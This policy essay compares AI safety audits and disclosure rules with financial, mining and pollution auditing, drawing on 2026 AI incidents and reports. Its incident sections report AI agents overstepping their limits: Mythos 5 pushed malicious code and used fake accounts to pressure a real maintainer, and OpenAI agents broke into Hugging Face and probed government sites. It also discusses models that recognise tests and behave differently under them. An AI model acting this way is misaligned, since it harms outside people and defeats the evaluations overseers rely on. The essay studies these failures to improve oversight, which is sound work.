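| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a billion uses |
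|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Financial auditors need far smaller samples than safety testers do. An auditor checking whether managers approve payments properly might examine 60 payments. If all 60 were properly approved, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all payments were not. That is usually good enough, because she knows the size of every payment and can check the largest ones individually. A safety tester can't pick out the most dangerous conversations in advance, and a single one might do more harm than all the others together.

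The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same question are hardly independent, so the developer may learn little more from them than from a few dozen different questions. Attackers choose prompts deliberately, trying new ones until one works and then sharing it with others.

Developers can make their samples more realistic. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how a model would behave after release, and that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method could detect only behavior that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages, so a rarer failure could still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

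### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects one. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

The best evidence on whether a model's safety can be audited comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations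 in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

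The researchers also read the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its limits. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had become safer or had become better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

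Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, so the 32% figure could be too high. But the researchers advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that the maintainer it attacked in July was simulated, when he was a real person.

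An auditor who asks a model what it would do should trust the answer no more than a manager's word. In a simulated replay of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, it attacked anyway in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

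Anthropic has also tried to detect test awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal signals suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. An auditor would need that estimate to correct the test results. Counting barrels in a warehouse requires no such correction, although auditors sometimes count the stock in all warehouses on the same day because a dishonest manager could move barrels between them.

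### What METR could conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an audit opinion on how models behave. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, three METR researchers assessed whether "low" was right.

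Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. An accounting firm that had read only management's own report would have no basis for an audit opinion.

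The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than trust in the safeguards or the alignment training, and that reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An accountant in that position would probably issue a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that she lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion.

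METR (2026) had given a similarly divided verdict in May on an earlier report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. One fault was a simple counting error of the kind auditors are good at finding. In summarizing a survey about use of the model inside the company, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

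By November METR had far more access, including extensive confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check only a limited part of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, a problem auditors seldom have with bank statements.

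### Gold that nobody has dug up

Securities regulators must also deal with claims that cannot be checked the way a completed sale can. A mining company's main asset, for example, may be ore deep underground, which geologists estimate from a limited number of drill holes.

In the 1990s a small Canadian company, Bre-X, announced a gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia that it eventually estimated at about 71 million ounces. Investors valued the company at roughly C$6 billion. Somebody had been adding gold to the crushed rock before it went to the laboratory. Geologists normally keep half of each drill core so that others can test it later, but Bre-X crushed nearly all of its core. In March 1997 a prospective partner, Freeport-McMoRan, drilled next to Bre-X's holes and found almost no gold. Independent consultants confirmed the fraud in May.

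Canada tightened its mining disclosure rules in 2001. A "qualified person" must take responsibility for a company's technical claims. This is an engineer or geoscientist who has at least five years' experience and belongs to a professional body. They normally visit the site, explain how they checked the data, and sign the report. At important moments, such as a first listing, they must also be independent of the company. The rules classify mineral resources as "inferred", "indicated" or "measured" by how well the sampling supports them. The SEC adopted similar rules in 2018 but did not require independence.

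AI developers could copy much of this. A named expert could sign each major safety claim and grade the evidence behind it. A claim might be graded "inferred" if it rests on one team's tests, and "measured" if several outside laboratories have reproduced the results. These labels would apply to each claim, unlike the Assurance Levels proposed for AI audits, which grade the depth of the whole audit. Developers could also keep the exact version of the model they tested, with complete transcripts, much as mining companies keep half of each drill core.

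Geologists have two advantages over AI evaluators, though. First, the rock between two nearby drill holes usually resembles the rock in them, whereas a small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer from a model. Second, mining shows whether the geologist's estimate was right, but a first year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a model's safety rating was right, because the developer may have been lucky.

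### Going-concern opinions and forecasts

Auditors make one regular judgment about the future when they decide whether to warn of "substantial doubt" that a company will survive the next year. They base the warning on evidence such as repeated losses or a loan the company can't repay, and the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that the company will survive.

Auditors' warnings that a company may fail are unreliable. Studies of American bankruptcies have found that a large minority of failed companies, sometimes around half, had received no warning in their last audit report. Most companies that do receive one survive the following year. Investors still find the warnings useful, because an auditor who knows the company well has named specific reasons for concern.

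An AI auditor could likewise report substantial doubt that a developer's safeguards would hold for the next six months, citing reasons such as a test that the latest models all pass or a sharp rise in models' awareness of being tested. The October METR review was much like this in substance. An auditor needs less evidence to express doubt than to certify safety, so this kind of opinion suits the present state of the science. But it would lose its value if auditors gave every developer the same warning, as they might be tempted to do to protect themselves.

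Forecasts are another close parallel, because "this model poses a low risk" is a prediction about a product with no history. Accountants can examine whether a forecast's assumptions give it a reasonable basis, but they don't certify that it will come true, and their report warns that actual results will usually differ. In Hong Kong, a company that puts a profit forecast in its prospectus must state the main assumptions. Its accountants report on the calculations, and its sponsor confirms that the directors made the forecast after due and careful enquiry.

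Since 1995, a safe harbour in American law has shielded listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label them as forecasts and warn of the main factors that could change the outcome. Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company going public has published no earlier forecasts that investors could compare with its results, so there is less reason to trust its optimism. Partly because of this exclusion, American companies rarely put financial forecasts in their first prospectus.

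A newly released model is in much the same position as a company new to the stock market. Rules could require its developer to list the assumptions behind a "low" rating, for example that nobody steals the weights, that customers can't switch off the safety filters, and that the model has only the tools it had during testing. An auditor can check each assumption on the day of release and again later. If one fails in the second month, readers will know the rating no longer holds.

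### Auditing procedures and auditing behavior

Checking those assumptions mostly means checking what the developer does, which auditors are already good at. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that was part of its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. The company hadn't noticed the gap at the time. An auditor might have found it within weeks, without a theory of how the model thinks, by sending a harmless test request through every product each month to see whether the classifier caught the request.

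An audit of a model's behavior has to establish how the model will act in situations nobody has tried. Today, an auditor can responsibly say more about some claims than about others.

| Developer's claim | What an auditor can check | Confidence available today |
|---|---|---|
| We ran every test our framework requires | Logs, dates and sign-offs | High, if the logs are complete |
| Our filters screened all traffic this year | Configuration records and test requests | High |
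| The model scored 12% on this test | Repeat the test on the same version | High, but only for those conditions |
| The model can do this dangerous task | Watch it succeed | High |
| The model can't do this dangerous task | Try hard and fail | Low to moderate |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | The argument and its assumptions | An informed opinion, as METR gave |

The evidence therefore supports auditing an AI developer's procedures now and issuing a formal opinion on them, but it doesn't yet support a similar opinion on a model's behavior. Financial auditors test a company's controls and must also test its important balances directly, because a well-run approval system doesn't prove that the cash is there. An audit of an AI developer's procedures doesn't include a comparable direct test of the model's behavior.

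Outsiders should still test models, because a test that finds something dangerous is reliable evidence. They could report the results in the format of an accountant's agreed-upon procedures report, which describes exactly what the accountant did and found but gives no opinion. An AI evaluator could report, for example, that it ran 1,000 listed tests on a particular version of a model and saw no failures, and that the model showed signs of recognizing the test in 430 of them.

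## What should trigger disclosure, and how often it must be renewed

A test report is most useful before anyone can be hurt, and it loses value each time the developer changes the model. Disclosure rules therefore have to set a date for the first report and a schedule for renewing it. Securities law requires a prospectus when a company offers shares to the public, which works because outsiders can't lose money on shares that nobody has sold them. But a model can harm outsiders before its developer offers it to anyone.

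### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that when some staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were also part of an internal exercise. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

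In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it planned to release next. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

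OpenAI halted training again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says the decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of several summer incidents in which agents searching federal websites went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* links the pause, which ended on 1 October, to a research model that had gained limited internet access. That model had no customers, so California's law did not require a public report on it.

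OpenAI now favors an earlier trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Preparedness Framework* had already required safeguards during development for any model rated "critical", "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company gave GPT-6 Astra that rating before releasing it.

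### From training to published weights

At least five events could trigger a report. With each one, the developer knows more and the number of people at risk grows.

| Event | What the developer can report | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Its plans for isolating, monitoring and stopping the run | Anyone the model reaches if isolation fails |
| Internal use | Early test results and the model's permissions | The same people, more easily if the model has tools and network access |
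| Limited access | Fuller test results and safeguards | Also the targets of a few selected customers |
| General release | The same, with evidence from limited use | Also the targets of any customer |
| Publication of weights | The same, with tests of modified versions | The targets of anyone with a copy, indefinitely |

A developer can't describe the behavior of a model it hasn't trained, so a report at the start of training would mostly be a containment plan. The plan is still worth requiring, since a containment failure preceded OpenAI's September pause. It should probably go to a regulator, because publishing it would reveal the run to competitors months in advance.

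Internal use is the largest gap in the present rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which are trained to comply with any request. Staff may also let these models change the company's code or start training runs, so a flaw in one can affect models released later. California and New York define "deploy" as giving a third party access, so the public reports they require are not due until release. Both states require a risk review before a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word.

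Legislators could have defined deployment more broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that most of the legal definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than a public or commercial release. SB 53, which California enacted five months later, ruled out that reading. A federal bill from the same month, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had a similar gap. It would have barred uncooperative developers from deploying a model, but it counted only access outside the developer's custody as deployment. Kwon and Casper observe that a company could have used a powerful model internally for years without the ban ever applying.

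The start of internal use is hard to date because it is often gradual. A few researchers try a model, a team starts to rely on it, and eventually it writes much of the company's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. This would make a good trigger for disclosure because access records should show when a model first got permission to change training code, and an auditor could check that date.

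Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long these models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how hard the company has tried to defeat its own monitoring. They would send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders, partly because a public report of a large shift in computing power toward internal research might push rivals to make the same shift.

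Giving a few customers early access to a model resembles a private sale of shares, which usually needs no registration because the buyers can supposedly look after themselves. A bank with early access can also look after itself, but its expertise doesn't protect a hospital that another early customer uses the model to attack. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers, which is a reason to accept a shorter report but not to waive it. California's law probably requires a report even for limited access, since early customers are third parties.

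### What the thresholds measure

A trigger also needs a threshold, or every student who trained a small model would have to file. Thresholds in securities law are mostly based on the number of investors who could lose money or the number of shares they hold. There is no comparable way to count the people an AI model endangers. The number of users gives some indication of how many people a faulty chatbot could mislead, but one user may be enough to attack a hospital with a model's help.

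Legislators therefore use 10^26 training operations as a rough proxy for a model's capability, and $500 million in revenue as a rough proxy for the company's resources.

Suppose a startup trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second. The training uses about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws, so those laws wouldn't apply to the startup at all. But if its method is five times as efficient as a larger rival's, the model could be about as capable as one the rival trained with 10^26 operations. European law would presume that the startup's model carried systemic risk, because the threshold there is 10^25.

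Suppose a laboratory with $5 billion in funding and no products or revenue trains a model with 10^27 operations to do its own research. Without revenue, it isn't a "large" developer and doesn't have to provide a safety framework or risk summaries. A fast-growing company can also stay below the threshold for a while, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If its revenue rises from $400 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028, it won't count as large until January 2029.

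The computing threshold may also become harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models like it also perform better when they get more computing power to answer each question, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also unclear whether the count should include computing power spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that failed and had to restart. Two states could count differently and so disagree about whether the law covers the same model.

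Measuring capability directly would avoid some of this. Hassabis's proposed standards body would use benchmark scores, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. They have less reason to avoid looking if an outside body runs the tests, though that body still has to know the model exists.

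### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers rather than to particular models. They see AI developers as more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

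Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Separate reports on the two models could both be reassuring even if the models were dangerous when used together.

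Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would include the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales, if it spent the money quickly enough. Spending also appears in a company's accounts, which financial auditors already check.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a "new" model. Developers often make models by retraining or combining old ones, and a report on every small adjustment would be excessive. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require regular reports on new capabilities across everything a company trains, stores or runs. The company would report separately on any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

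One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. But banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think their approach would still be necessary then, but on regulating everyone else they admit, "we do not have any very good answer".

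| Case | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | $1 billion research spending | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with an efficient method | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if testers get the model |
| Rich laboratory with no sales | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Catch it if testers get the model |
| Many small models working together | May miss them | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Catch them only if tested together |
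| Ordinary model, once computing is cheap | Covers it needlessly | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Leave it out |

A customer or a hospital also needs information about particular models, which a general report on the company may not provide. It makes sense to combine the two approaches, with company-wide duties for developers that spend heavily and a capability test as a backstop. The EU's AI Act has such a backstop, since the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. The startup's model could be covered that way, but only after officials learned of it.

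### Annual, quarterly and event-driven reports

A prospectus soon goes out of date, so a listed American company keeps reporting after its offering. It files an annual report on Form 10-K, three shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K to announce each important event.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting*, proposed in May 2026, would let companies replace quarterly reports with a single half-year report. It would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended (XBRL US, 2026). Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* describes the aim as cutting costs while preserving timely disclosure of material events. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* adds that companies could still announce quarterly figures on Form 8-K. Investor groups, including the CFA Institute, warned that the change would widen information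 gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

If something goes wrong at Alder on 2 January 2027 and isn't serious enough for an 8-K, Alder would disclose it by 10 May in a quarterly report due within 40 days of the quarter's end. If Alder reported only every six months, it could wait until 9 August. A seven-month delay may be tolerable for a pesticide company, but an AI developer could release several models in that time.

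Even quarterly reports can miss a great deal. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different model, but the developer has reported nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. The quarterly filing then gives the state a summary without the underlying test data.

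Under securities law, a company that sells securities over a long period must update its prospectus for changes that are fundamental "individually or in the aggregate". A similar rule could require an AI developer to compare its current model with the version in its last report, so that fifty small changes would count as one large one. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. With both rules in place, a developer couldn't put off a report indefinitely by calling every update minor.

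### A shelf registration for AI developers

A company that sells bonds several times a year would waste effort writing a full prospectus for each sale. Shelf registration lets an established issuer file a base prospectus once and sell securities under it for up to three years. The base prospectus describes the company and the kinds of securities it may offer. The company's later annual, quarterly and event-driven reports automatically become part of it. For each sale, the company adds a supplement with the price, the terms and any special risks, and can complete the sale within days.

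Under the rules in force in early 2026, a company normally had to file its reports on time for a year to qualify for this privilege, and it lost access to the short form if it fell behind. Companies with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors could use a shelf as soon as they filed it. Alder, with $200 million, would have had to wait for the SEC to declare its registration effective.

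An AI developer could file a base document covering:

- who makes safety decisions and who can stop a release;
- how it protects model weights and isolates models during training;
- which tests it runs, and what result would make it hold a model back;
- how it uses models internally;
- its record of incidents.

Each model's supplement would identify the exact version, give the test results, list the safeguards and explain any departure from the base document. It might run to ten or twenty pages, which would be much easier to read than a 120-page system card.

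OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is already roughly a base document, and its system cards are roughly supplements. A rule could require every supplement to use the base document's categories. An official could then spot an omission, such as the risk tiers missing from the Astra card, in minutes.

Shelf registration fits AI less well when a new model is much more capable than the last. Another bond from Alder is much like the previous one, but Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The short supplement should therefore be available only for models within limits that the base document sets in advance. A model that exceeded them would need a full report and time for outsiders to read it. A developer that concealed an incident could lose the right to use the short supplement for a year, which might hurt more than a $1 million fine.

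### Release dates and audit times

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, according to its *Safety* news page, announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at most about two months later. The moderate level of audit that Brundage and colleagues want for leading developers takes at least months. A four-month audit of Astra that began on the day of its release would have finished in January, after OpenAI had announced a newer model. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report had the same problem, because it covered the July models and Anthropic had newer ones by then.

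More staff would help only up to a point. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He also wants an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team. Assembling a new team like this for each model could take longer than the interval between releases.

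Accountants audit a company's accounts once a year and review its quarterly figures more lightly. When the company sells bonds, they give the underwriters a comfort letter instead of conducting a new audit. In the letter they can state that nothing they have seen suggests certain figures have materially worsened. They normally do so only if fewer than 135 days have passed since the end of the last period they audited or reviewed.

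AI auditors could work the same way. They would examine the developer thoroughly once a year, then check briefly before each release that the company ran the promised tests on the right version and that the assumptions behind its last audit still hold. Three weeks can be enough for useful work. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities in that time by attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. If the last full audit was too old, or the new model was far more capable, the developer would have to wait for a longer examination.

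### Models that nobody can recall

How much a developer should check before a release depends partly on whether it can reverse the release. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, and an exchange can halt it within minutes. Either step stops new buyers from paying a price based on false information, though it doesn't refund anyone.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has a similar power. It can tighten the filters, block a customer or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did under government pressure in June 2026. Attackers then lose the tool, though the victims of earlier attacks still suffer. It is therefore reasonable to allow the release of a hosted model with a short supplement and a quick check, provided somebody keeps watching and can order a withdrawal.

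Publishing a model's weights should trigger the fullest report and a waiting period, even if the developer has already reported on the hosted version. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't retrieve the copies or make anyone install a correction, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer may still warn hospitals in a later report, but it can no longer limit what attackers do with the model.

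A developer could also host the model for a few months before publishing its weights, and keep the weights private if serious problems appeared. Testers couldn't learn from this hosting period what people could do by retraining the model, so they would have to retrain it themselves before the weights were released.

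## Who pays the auditor, and who is liable for a false statement

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights will hope for a favorable report from whoever tests the model. Under the Illinois law, it will also choose and pay its auditor. Companies that sell shares do the same, and an accountant who objects to a client's figures may lose the client. The investors who rely on her opinion can't prevent this. Securities law tries to keep her honest by limiting her other dealings with the company and making her liable for a careless opinion.

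### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss the finance chief's conflicts of interest. They decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015).

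Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents from the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its American licenses, and its rivals bought most of the business. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm's reputation was already beyond repair, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Besides giving the board's audit committee authority over the auditor, Sarbanes-Oxley led to new independence rules in 2003, which the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* summarizes:

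- An auditor may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits.
- The audit committee must approve any service the auditor does sell, and the company must publish the fees.
- The partners in charge of an audit must hand it over after five or seven years, depending on their role.
- If a member of the audit team takes a senior job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.
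- An audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client other services.

The company still pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), but Congress did not require it.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies, publishes the share of audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, according to the PCAOB's report on Deloitte (2026). *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

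| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than those in the table. The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

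CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the audits improved so much in one year. The earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate between 14% and 17%, and the odds of such a large drop by chance were about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board may have removed findings its staff had proposed, but says this is speculation. The law keeps draft reports secret, so the public can't compare them with the final versions.

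Enforcement has weakened too. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). An inspector of AI auditors would be just as exposed to a change of government. Requiring it to publish how many draft findings its board had removed would at least help outsiders notice if it became more lenient.

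### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

The system already had safeguards like those in American accounting. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

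Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in the Gujarat cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They took all 473 plants there that needed this kind of audit and randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

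Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system as well. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings.

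Random assignment, central payment and re-checks cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the problem, not a few dishonest firms.

The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator often cut off their electricity or threatened closure when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

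Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They warn that the effect might fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed price.

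### What an AI regime could copy

| Feature | In Gujarat | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | An agency assigns a qualified auditor for several years |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | Flat fee from a levy on developers |
| Re-checks | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model |
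| Bonus | Higher pay for accurate readings | Higher pay for test results that the second team can reproduce |

The fund would be easy to finance. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year and re-checks added a fifth to the cost, it would need $12 million a year.

Random assignment is harder to copy because an AI auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues recognize the same problem in financial auditing and suggest assignments longer than a year. A non-renewable three-year term would also remove the auditor's reason to please the developer, as long as she couldn't expect a job there afterwards.

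Re-checks would catch an auditor who invented or bungled a test, but not a model that can detect tests, since both teams could get the same misleading result and the first auditor would collect her bonus. The bonus also shouldn't apply to a judgment such as "low risk", because there is no second measurement to compare it with.

An honest audit must also have consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they risked losing their electricity, while a developer that gets a bad audit in Illinois risks a small fine.

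### The supply of AI assessors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the experiment's first year. Nobody keeps an official count of organizations that can assess a frontier AI model, and California's register of AI auditors doesn't have to open until 2029. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, said that few outside organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments.

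*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces who ran and funded 519 evaluations in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them in-house. The same few outside organizations recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small group of charities, companies and governments. The data cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the actual ties may be closer.

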